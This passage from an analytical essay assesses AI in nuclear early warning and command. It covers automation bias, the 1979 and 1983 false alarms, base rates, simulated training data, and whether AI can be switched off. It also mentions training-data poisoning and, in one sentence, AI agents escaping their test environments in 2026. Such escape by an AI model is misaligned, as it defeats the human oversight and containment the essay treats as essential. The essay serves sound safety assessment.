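Lin objected that a human in the loop might know only what the AI has provided. To judge an output, a reviewer therefore needs some information that did not pass through the AI, such as reports received directly from a radar station. The reviewer also needs the skill to interpret that information, the authority to reject the output, and some assurance that they won't be punished for doing so.

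An officer can detect an error and still be unable to stop it. Suppose software issues an alert that it rates as highly confident, but a radar station reports to the duty officer that its screens are empty. If standing orders require the officer to pass on every such alert, the officer will pass this one on despite having found the mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) warn in *What is Human in Judgment?* that military procedures could instruct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would blame the organisation for the resulting errors, because the operator was following procedure.

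Fear of blame could have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcomes were equivalent. An officer who overrides a correct warning has visibly done something wrong, while one who lets a false warning through can say that the system raised it. If commanders judge officers the same way, officers have a reason to let warnings through.

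AI can also reduce the number of people able to check its work. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Twenty people may be able to approve the results, but they could hardly redo the work independently.

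### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI usually distinguish three human roles. With a human in the loop, the system can't act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. A warning tool, for example, might hold an alert until an officer releases it, send the alert unless an officer stops it within 30 seconds, or send it immediately.

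The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment notes that automation bias can turn a human in the loop into a human on the loop. An officer who approves every alert without checking it is only watching the AI decide, even though the software and the rules haven't changed.

Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security, makes a similar point in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He writes that in many systems with a nominal human in or on the loop, the human role "is often reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight". He wants governments to be able to show that their human control is real. For nuclear command and control, he would accept a human either in or on the loop. That is surprisingly permissive if it includes the launch order, because a system with a human on the loop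 would fire unless someone stopped it.

Sun also proposes logging the cases in which an AI system's decisions differ sharply from what its users expected. A commander could extend that log to record how often reviewers reject an output and how often those rejections are correct. If officers had approved all of the last 500 outputs, including some that later proved wrong, the commander would have good reason to doubt that they were checking the outputs.

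### November 1979: the sensors disagreed with the display

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 is the main historical case for Lin's argument. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story of a misplaced training tape a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its output "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". NORAD's commander later acknowledged nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

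*NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), gave President Carter the official explanation of a false missile warning. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack on their display was false, and correctly began the procedures for a mass missile raid. But the warning satellites and radars were working normally, and some of their data reached other headquarters without going through NORAD's computer. Within 60 seconds, officials at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that the data did not fit a real attack. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200.

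According to Brown, officials in an emergency conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. The officials never convened the higher-level conference that would have included the president.

In 1979, simulated attack data reached NORAD's display, but the direct feeds from the sensors showed no attack. An AI that took its data from NORAD's computer would probably have been fooled, whereas one connected to the direct feeds would have had evidence that something was wrong. Lin's claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI would almost certainly have believed the attack therefore needs some qualification. It would hold for a simulation that contaminated every feed, because nothing in the data would then show that the attack was simulated.

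The incident gives a stronger reason to worry about how such an AI would present its results. People at three headquarters could compare what they saw, which they could not have done if software had merged all the feeds and sent everyone the same conclusion.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, nearly passed a false alarm on to the president. According to Robert Gates, a former CIA director, an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, then called back to say that it was an all-out one. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, the aide called again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, links it to a similar alarm on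 3 June 1980. Despite his experience and access to the president, Brzezinski could not have found the error without the other sensors.

Brown told Carter that the system had worked, and that it put human judgement "in a position to override computer mistakes", though he was defending a system run by his own department. He wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same false alarm could have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been more tense. Either would have made the warning look more plausible to the people checking it.

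### September 1983: the attack was too small

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker near Moscow that monitored a new satellite warning system. The system indicated that the United States had launched one land-based missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Investigators later concluded that the system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

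Ground radars could not yet have detected missiles at that distance, so Petrov had to decide before another kind of sensor could confirm or rule out an attack. By his later account, he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Both reasons relied on knowledge beyond the data on his screen.

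Petrov reasoned well that an attack with five missiles was implausible, but the same reasoning could lead an officer to dismiss a true warning, because a real attack could begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. Petrov said afterwards that he had been far from certain. Programmers could also give an AI his rule, but only if they had thought of the situation beforehand.

Petrov had the authority to report a malfunction, but his superiors did not reward him for doing so and reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly during the alarm. Another officer who heard about this might well have decided it was safer to pass the next warning up the chain.

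Petrov's case doesn't show that officers generally catch such errors. He became famous because he was right, and we can't tell from one case how often other officers would have made the same choice. Experiments can at least put many people in the same position.

### Experiments with aircraft identification

Automation bias has contributed to deaths in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed and helped cause three deaths. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

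To study the bias, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

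People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures measure reliance, which isn't always a mistake, since switching to a correct answer is a good use of the AI.

Kahn and colleagues looked at the mistakes separately when they repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured the effect of AI advice using only the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

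| | West Point cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| AI was right and the participant did not switch, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the third row adjust for age, sex, practice accuracy, and knowledge and opinions of AI. With these adjustments, the cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI. Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

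The result is encouraging, but it offers little reassurance to someone assessing a nuclear warning system. The cadets were volunteers from an introductory course, about 45% of those invited, and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, where someone acts on bad advice. It could not test errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert, such as when a warning system misses an attack.

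Both experiments also asked people to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Many real tools show their conclusion at once, and a person who has not yet formed an independent view may find that conclusion harder to resist. Most participants also received the adviser's input only a few times. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who had worked for years with a warning tool that was nearly always right would thus be more prone to these errors than the cadets were.

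### Distrust of a correct system

People can also reject a machine's correct output, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The people on the plane would have lived if the crew had deferred to the system.

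Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that aversion is much more common than automation bias, and that the cadets were no better than anyone else at avoiding it. However, they count participants as following advice only if they switched answers. The 236 cadets each completed five rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. Their total is 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the cadet had already given the answer that the AI then recommended. A cadet who was right from the start would therefore count as rejecting correct advice, and the 44.4% would be weak evidence of distrust.

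*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence from more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 80% of the time. They mostly stuck to what they already thought, which protected them from bad advice but also led them to reject good advice.

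In missile warning, operators who distrust the automated system could dismiss a warning of a real attack. False alarms make that more likely, and NORAD's computers produced four in the seven months from November 1979. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained at the time of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

### Tests under pressure, and training

The Federation of American Scientists memo cites no experiment to support its call for tests with tired or pressured operators, but Horowitz and Kahn's results offer a little support. In the harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Some of that increase was reasonable, because they could see less of the aircraft.

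Testers could measure the bias, though not remove it, by giving tired officers a mixture of true and false warnings and counting how many false ones they caught. The count would also help anyone trying to calculate the chance of an accident. But a test on the live warning system could itself cause a false alarm. The 1979 alarm began when test data reached a live display, and Brown responded by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. A crew that expects a test will be more alert than usual. Testers would get more realistic results from a replica with no connection to the warning system, though even there the officers would know that no war was about to start.

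The West Point results are the best evidence for training, since cadets study both military decision-making and AI. Kahn and colleagues admit they can't prove that training made the difference. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, although the difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice accuracy. Knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introductory course could backfire by moving people from no knowledge of AI to the level at which they rely on it most. Training in the task itself, with practice at finding planted errors, seems more promising, but neither experiment tested it.

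Having the AI explain its answer may not help reviewers catch its errors. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, expert dermatologists did no better with advice and an explanation than with advice alone.

### Withholding the machine's answer

Berger and colleagues tested a more promising method, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues calculated how this would have performed by combining decisions that people in the ten datasets had made without AI help. In every dataset, the method would have been more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, with an overall gain of 4.45 percentage points. It would have needed the second person in between 22% and 49% of cases.

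The method did better on average because the AI was right 77% of the time, but its results when the AI was wrong are a serious problem for nuclear warning. It did about 10 points better than giving advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI, and rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time. None of the ten tasks was military, and all of them counted every kind of error equally. In missile warning, a false alarm that leads to a launch is far worse than a delay.

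A warning centre could keep the separate judgements but treat an attack as confirmed only if the AI and both officers reached that conclusion independently, rather than letting the second officer break a tie. The officers would need their own feeds from the sensors, like those that exposed the false alarm in 1979. A false alarm would then be confirmed only if all three made the same mistake. However, a single mistaken officer could block a true warning, which matters most to a state that relies on launch on warning.

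## Whether the output can be checked against known answers

An officer who reviews a warning judges one output at a time. Measuring how often the software is wrong requires comparing many outputs with the right answers. Two of Lin's criteria, ground truth (an independent record of the right answers) and a civilian counterpart, concern this kind of evidence. They overlap because commercial experience is most useful where firms could check whether their systems were right.

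### Scoring a model

Developers usually score a model on data they held back from training. They might train it on 70% of the cases, run it on the other 30% and compare its outputs with the recorded answers. A single accuracy figure can hide a serious weakness, so they also count the real cases the model missed and the false alarms it raised.

Suppose a model examines the records of 1,000 missile components, 50 of which later failed. It flags 60 components, including 45 of the 50 that failed. The model caught 90% of the failures, and a quarter of its warnings were false. A maintenance officer can weigh those figures against the price of spare parts and the consequences of a failure.

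The record gets harder to keep once the model is in use. If a crew replaces every component the model flags, nobody learns whether those components would have failed. The crew can find out in some cases by inspecting the components it removes, or by running a sample of them on a test bench until they break.

Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against ground truth. He adds that the underlying data must be comprehensive, accurate and timely. If technicians kept careless logs, a model tested against them could score well by reproducing their mistakes.

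### Which nuclear tasks have known answers

| Task | Answers available for testing | What the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting part failures | Maintenance records and inspections | Faults that have not yet appeared |
| Choosing a cruise missile's flight path | Calculated fuel use and exposure to known radars | Air defences that nobody has found |
| Detecting a missile launch | Test launches, and days without any launch | A real nuclear attack |
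| Recommending a course of action | Very few, since a leader tries only one option | What the other options would have led to |
| Judging an adversary's intent | No reliable record | Whether the adversary meant to attack |

Missile detection can be partly checked against known answers. When a country test-fires a missile, developers can check whether the sensors and software detected it. But a test usually involves one missile in peacetime, while a real attack might involve hundreds, along with jamming and attacks on the sensors, and nobody has recordings of that.

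Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) reports that Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that using AI to process warning data was an optimisation question, citing pattern recognition, classification and the calculation of flight paths. Paul Scharre, who opposed AI in nuclear command and control, replied: "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" Both have a point, but about different tasks. Test launches can show whether software calculates a missile's path correctly, but not whether it would recognise the start of a nuclear war.

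Lin regards using AI to judge intent as inherently risky. If an adversary moves its missiles out of their bases and the crisis then ends peacefully, analysts may never learn whether it was preparing to attack, bluffing or protecting the missiles.

His proposals for controlling access to nuclear weapons include one whose output is easy to check and one whose output is hard to check. AI could identify authorised staff, for instance from the way they walk, and testers could score it on people whose identity they already know. AI could also search records for signs that someone was no longer reliable enough to work with nuclear weapons, such as money troubles or drug misuse, and flag them for human review. If the reviewers then moved that person to other work, nobody would find out whether the person had been a danger.

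### Optimisation and advice

Lin considers AI better suited to optimisation than to recommending courses of action. In an optimisation task, people settle the goal and the measure of success beforehand. For example, a planner might want the route that exposes a cruise missile to enemy radar for the fewest minutes without exhausting its fuel. Anyone with the same map can calculate the radar exposure and fuel use for two routes and see which is better.

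A recommended course of action can't be checked against a known answer. Suppose software advises a president to put bombers on alert, the president does so, and the crisis ends without a war. The alert may have deterred the opponent, made no difference, or nearly caused a war. Advisers might even disagree about whether the result was a success, for example if the opponent backed down and then began building more missiles.

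Software that gives advice usually includes some optimisation, such as calculating how soon bombers could take off. A tester can score that part separately, but a good score for take-off times is not evidence that sending the bombers is wise.

### How often an alarm would be real

Very good test scores can mislead when the event is rare. In an example with invented numbers, the probability of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a day without an attack.

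Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that an alarm is real:

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

So an alarm from this sensor is real about 1% of the time. Over 100 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 10,099 alarms would be real. Overall accuracy would be a useless score here, because a system that never raised an alarm would be right on 999,999 days in every million.

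*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies this reasoning to the US nuclear warning system, and identifies the evidence for estimating the probabilities as one of the main problems. The false-alarm rate is one of the easier probabilities to estimate, because every ordinary day provides a test and everyone later knows that no attack took place. The rate in the example, one false alarm in about 27 years, is too low, since NORAD's computers produced several between November 1979 and June 1980.

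Nobody can measure the daily probability of an attack in the same way, and it changes with events. If a crisis raised it to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same sensor would be real about 91% of the time. An AI that reported a probability of attack would need an estimate of this daily probability, whether its developers chose it openly or it came from the training data, and the president would have no record to check that estimate against.

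Knowing more about the sensor would not remove the danger. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that even with a good estimate of how often a sensor gives false alarms, whether one will occur on a given day is still a matter of chance. A false alarm could come during a crisis, when people have most reason to believe it.

### What a second sensor adds

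If a second sensor of the same quality is added, and its errors are fully independent of the first one's, the probability that both give a false alarm on the same day is 1 in 10,000 multiplied by 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100 million. Over 100 million days, both sensors would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, and both would give a false alarm on about one day without an attack. A double alarm would therefore be real about 99% of the time.

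This is a strong argument for the American two-sensor rule, though the rule misses slightly more attacks, since the pair confirms 98 where one sensor would have detected 99. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats this trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks as the key to most warning problems. Its model of an analyst's decision to raise the alarm or wait also allows for correlated signals, and sensors' errors may be correlated in practice.

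Suppose that some of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that triggers both sensors, such as a shared power fault or a bad software update. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the results are:

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False double alarms in 100 million days | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99% |
| 1% | 101 | 49% |
| 10% | 1,001 | 9% |
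| All | 10,000 | 1% |

If only one false alarm in a hundred has a cause common to both sensors, a double alarm is at least as likely to be false as real. If all of them do, the second sensor doesn't help distinguish false alarms from real ones.

A single AI model can cause the same problem even when the sensors are independent. Suppose both sensors feed one model, which falsely signals an attack on 1 day in 10,000 whatever the sensors show. If a leader sees only the model's conclusion, an alarm is again real only about 1% of the time. To keep alarms real 99% of the time, the model's own errors would have to cause false alarms on far fewer than 1 in 100 million days, which no practical series of tests could demonstrate.

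Saltini and colleagues expect the United States to use AI to combine data from its warning sensors, in order to reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster. This could work, since a model might detect a disagreement between sensors that a tired officer would miss. An assessor should still check whether each sensor's signal reaches people without passing through the model, as the direct feeds did in 1979.

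China may have less protection of this kind. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* judges that China's warning posture probably lacks a two-sensor safeguard. It adds that if China adopted one, Chinese interest in merging data from different sensors and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones could undermine it.

### Simulated attacks

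No modern warning system has recorded a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train and test a learned warning model partly on simulated ones. They always know the right answer in a simulation, and they can produce thousands of versions that vary the number of missiles, the weather and the satellite failures. But they can simulate only the kinds of attack they expect. A high score shows that the model recognises those kinds, and a real attack may be different.

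Radar research gives some idea of how much this matters. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), Camus, Monteux and colleagues, with funding from the French defence ministry, trained models to identify ten kinds of vehicle, most of them military, in radar images. They trained the models only on simulated images, then tested them on 3,203 real images from an airborne radar.

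| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| No radar reflections between vehicle and ground | 78% |
| Reflections from flat ground | 79% |
| Reflections from one rough surface | 82–86%, depending on the surface |
| Reflections from nine rough surfaces | 87% |

The models trained with nine surfaces scored about 94% on new simulated images, even though Camus and colleagues had deliberately made those images harder. So the simulated test overstated performance on real images by about seven points. Camus and colleagues could measure this gap, and how much the ground mattered, because they had real images for comparison. Developers of a nuclear warning model would have no real data from a full attack, and might never learn which important effect they had left out.

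The same group reports a bigger drop for a rival approach, which reached almost 95% on real images when the simulations closely matched the actual vehicles, but only 66% in a slightly less favourable test.

Using more than one simulator can help a little. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, reached almost 88% accuracy by training on images from two programs that simplify the physics in different ways. They hoped the two programs' errors would partly cancel out. The same approach could apply to warning systems. Two models trained on attacks from one simulator might miss the same kinds of attack, and their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

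### When conditions change

Models trained on real data have a related problem, because people may use them in conditions that differ from those in the data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at China's National University of Defense Technology compiled 194,324 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in *ATRNet-STAR*, taken from a drone over a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. They tested ten models, including their own SARATR-X, changing one condition at a time between training and testing.

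| Change between training and testing | SARATR-X | Best of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| None, with images drawn at random from the same collection | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Different radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Steeper viewing angle | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| From sandstone and bare soil to city, factory and woodland | 19.5% | 33.6% |

In woodland alone, SARATR-X was right 2.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among 40 types. Having fewer training images in the change-of-scene test explains little of the fall, because the model scored 85.2% in another test with a similarly small training set but similar conditions in training and testing.

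Changing the radar band did little harm, but changing the scene made the model almost useless. A tester who had seen only the 96.4% figure could not have predicted either result. For a warning model, the equivalent change would be a crisis, with radars jammed, satellites damaged and forces moving in unfamiliar ways. In the debate, Scharre was particularly worried that a system might be accurate throughout peacetime, win people's trust, and then fail in those conditions.

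A system trained on varied data also needs varied tests. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon whose developers train it on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate Europe. As they tune it to do well in those tests, its performance elsewhere may decline without anyone noticing.

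Older technology can fail in the same way. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that unusual sunlight caused the Soviet false alarm of September 1983.

### What commercial experience proves

According to Lin, a military project with a commercial counterpart has experience to build on and established measures of success, though the military may still need a tailored system. In predictive maintenance, for example, companies that run large fleets of aircraft or lorries see many similar parts fail and soon find out whether a forecast was right. Their experience can show that the general method works and which errors to expect.

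Results from airliners can't show that the method will work equally well on nuclear missiles. An airliner flies on most days, whereas a missile may stand in a silo for decades, so age may damage its parts more than use does. The United States also has only about 400 Minuteman III missiles to collect data from. An assessor would want the model scored on the missiles' own maintenance records, but much of the evidence for the two criteria would then be the same.

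Image recognition also has a large civilian counterpart. Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including ConvNeXt, a general image-recognition network not designed for radar. It scored 96.0% when the conditions matched, almost as high as their specialised model, but 16.5% when the scene changed. The civilian technology worked very well on a new kind of image, but that success did not predict how it would cope with new surroundings.

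Detecting gas leaks from space is more like missile warning, because the software has to pick out a plume against a confusing background. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) reported that false signals had so far prevented fully automatic operation. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) described a system in which machine learning identifies possible plumes and a physical model of the gas then scores them. The system far outperformed machine learning alone. In two years of data from EMIT, a NASA instrument, it found 157 methane releases that earlier work had missed.

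Designers of warning software could use this method to check each suspected launch against the physics of rocket exhaust. The check would use data from the same sensor, so it could not replace a second one. A warning centre also can't tolerate some errors that civilian users can, because a missed missile would land within half an hour. The 157 missed releases stayed in the archive until someone found them.

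Scharre compares nuclear command and control with self-driving cars. Developers of these cars have abundant data from real roads, yet the cars have still driven into concrete barriers and parked fire engines. He thinks such an error rate may be tolerable on the road but is far too high for nuclear command and control. The crashes also revealed the faults to the developers. Attack-warning software has no comparable supply of real cases, and an enemy may be trying to deceive it.

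An assessor could also apply the civilian-counterpart criterion too generously. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that the gap between civilian and military uses of modern AI is unusually small, so almost any military application has some civilian counterpart. The fact that millions of people ask chatbots for advice is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would advise a president during a nuclear crisis. The criterion is informative only if the civilian users do much the same task, with similar data, and can tell when the system is wrong.

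Commercial systems also improve because their users report failures and developers correct them. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) argues that armed forces should do the same, because testing will always miss some unforeseen cases. He gives the hypothetical example of a drone that mistakes civilians for targets when it sees a pattern on their clothing from a particular angle. The first such accident may be unavoidable, but a good reporting system could prevent the next. A warning centre can learn from false alarms that someone catches in time, but if a false alarm led to a launch, there might be nobody left to correct the system.

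## Separating the system, switching it off and limiting the damage

Even a well-tested application can fail in use. Lin's last two criteria, separability and damage limitation, concern what happens then.

If a developer claims that an AI is separable because operators can switch it off, an assessor should test the four assumptions behind that claim: someone will notice the failure, someone has the means and authority to disconnect the AI, everything else will keep working, and the staff still have the skill to do the task unaided.

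### Switching off a sensor-fusion tool

Suppose a warning centre uses an AI tool that combines satellite and radar data into one picture of a possible attack. Any officer will notice if the tool crashes, because the screen goes blank, but if it starts to miss launches, the display will look the same as on a quiet day. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for NTI, Hruby and Miller (2021) warn that an enemy could corrupt a model's training data, and that this is often hard to detect until the model makes a mistake. A confidence score is little help if the same corrupted model calculates it. Someone has to keep comparing the tool's picture with the separate sensor feeds, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that people who rely too much on AI stop monitoring it closely.

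An officer who notices the failure may be unable to act on it. Hruby and Miller describe a Russian arrangement in which an automated warning goes to the leadership while the duty officer reports on a separate channel. The officer can argue that the warning should go no further but, on this description, can't stop it alone. In another centre, the tool might run on a distant server that only the supplier can shut down, or the rules might require approval from a commander who is already in an emergency conference. Disconnecting the tool doesn't withdraw what it has already sent. If a planning system has copied its false tracks, someone has to find and delete those copies. AI agents got out of their test environments several times in 2026, which is a reason to test whether a system is isolated.

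The power to disconnect matters most when the AI acts without waiting for approval. According to Hruby and Miller, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued in February 2020 for having a human on the loop in missile detection, instead of in the loop, to take advantage of the machine's speed. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a similar idea in revised US targeting doctrine, which envisages systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the Pentagon did adopt the arrangement in the doctrine, human control would mostly mean being able to stop the system in time.

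The rest of the centre may also depend on the tool in ways nobody planned. Satellites and radars produce data in different formats, and software often has to convert the data before anyone can combine it. If the AI supplier built that conversion into the tool, switching the tool off would leave officers with feeds they couldn't display together. The problem would be worse if the tool also controlled where the radars pointed.

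By the time a system is switched off, the staff may have lost the skill to do its work. US early-warning radars are semi-automatic, and Hruby and Miller note that they rely on highly trained people, who also make the final check that a detection is valid. If a fusion tool took over that check, analysts would get less practice, and new ones might never learn to match a satellite detection with a radar track. There might also be too few analysts, since a commander who had cut the team because the tool made it faster couldn't rebuild it during an attack.

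A commander could check all four claims with drills on a replica of the warning system:

| Claim | Drill |
|---|---|
| Someone will notice | Make the tool hide a simulated launch, and time how long officers take to object |
| Someone can disconnect it | Ask the night shift to disconnect the tool without calling the supplier |
| The rest keeps working | Run the centre without the tool for a full day |
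| The staff have the skill | Have analysts assess recorded test launches from the separate feeds |

A replica keeps the drills off the live display, but it might not include every connection in the live system, so engineers would still need to trace those one by one.

### Losing a supplier

An AI system can become unavailable even when it works perfectly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to immediately stop using the technology of Anthropic, an American AI company. An earlier version of the paper quotes Anthropic as saying that its model Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) on the Defense Department's classified systems. Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations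 among Claude's uses.

The department did not switch the model off at once. Common Dreams quotes Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, as saying Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months to allow a "seamless transition". It also quotes a New York Times report that changing the software would take time and almost certainly cause disruption. Six months may be longer than necessary, and neither account concerns nuclear systems. But if a warning centre needed even a few days to switch to working without its AI, it would fail Lin's test of separability.

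The department was already trying to make AI easier to replace. Its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, issued under its secondary name, the Department of War (2026), requires modular systems with documented interfaces, so that another company can install a new component without the main contractor's help. This should also make it easier to disconnect a faulty model. However, a centre that can replace a model within a week may still be unable to work without one, which it would have to do during a crisis.

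### The official wording

Governments have promised in general terms to be able to switch off military AI. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in the text published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, calls for safeguards against failures in military AI. These safeguards include the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems", when those systems behave in unintended ways. The declaration also calls on states to check that updates to a self-learning system have not degraded its critical safety features.

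The US Defense Department had used similar language in February 2020, when it adopted five principles for AI. Crowell & Moring's *The JAIC Rolls Out DoD’s Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists them as responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability and governability, and says they apply to both combat and non-combat functions. The governability principle requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

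Both texts cover noticing a failure and disconnecting the system. Neither requires that the rest of the system keep working, or that people keep the skill to do the task themselves. A warning centre could therefore comply with both and still be unable to function after switching off its AI.

The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* explains that the declaration is not legally binding, so a government can ignore it without breaking any law. In 2025, Lin did not know whether the Trump administration would continue the declaration's approach.

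The status of the American principles in 2026 is less clear. The January memorandum doesn't mention them, but it orders officials to make all existing AI policy guidance consistent with its directives. One directive says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum also lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that this makes oversight a negotiable exception rather than a baseline.

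Some evidence also suggests that the principles survive in some form. The department's website still carried *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Lopez, 2020) after the department was renamed. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill refers to the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so later changes would not affect their meaning in that law. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) summarizes a June 2026 presidential memorandum as calling for national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable and controllable".

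The firmest requirement is section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which the new board can't waive because it is a statute. It requires the department to create a framework for assessing AI. According to Lawfare, the framework must cover testing, security and "compliance with ethical principles". As Lawfare describes it, though, the section doesn't specifically require an off switch.

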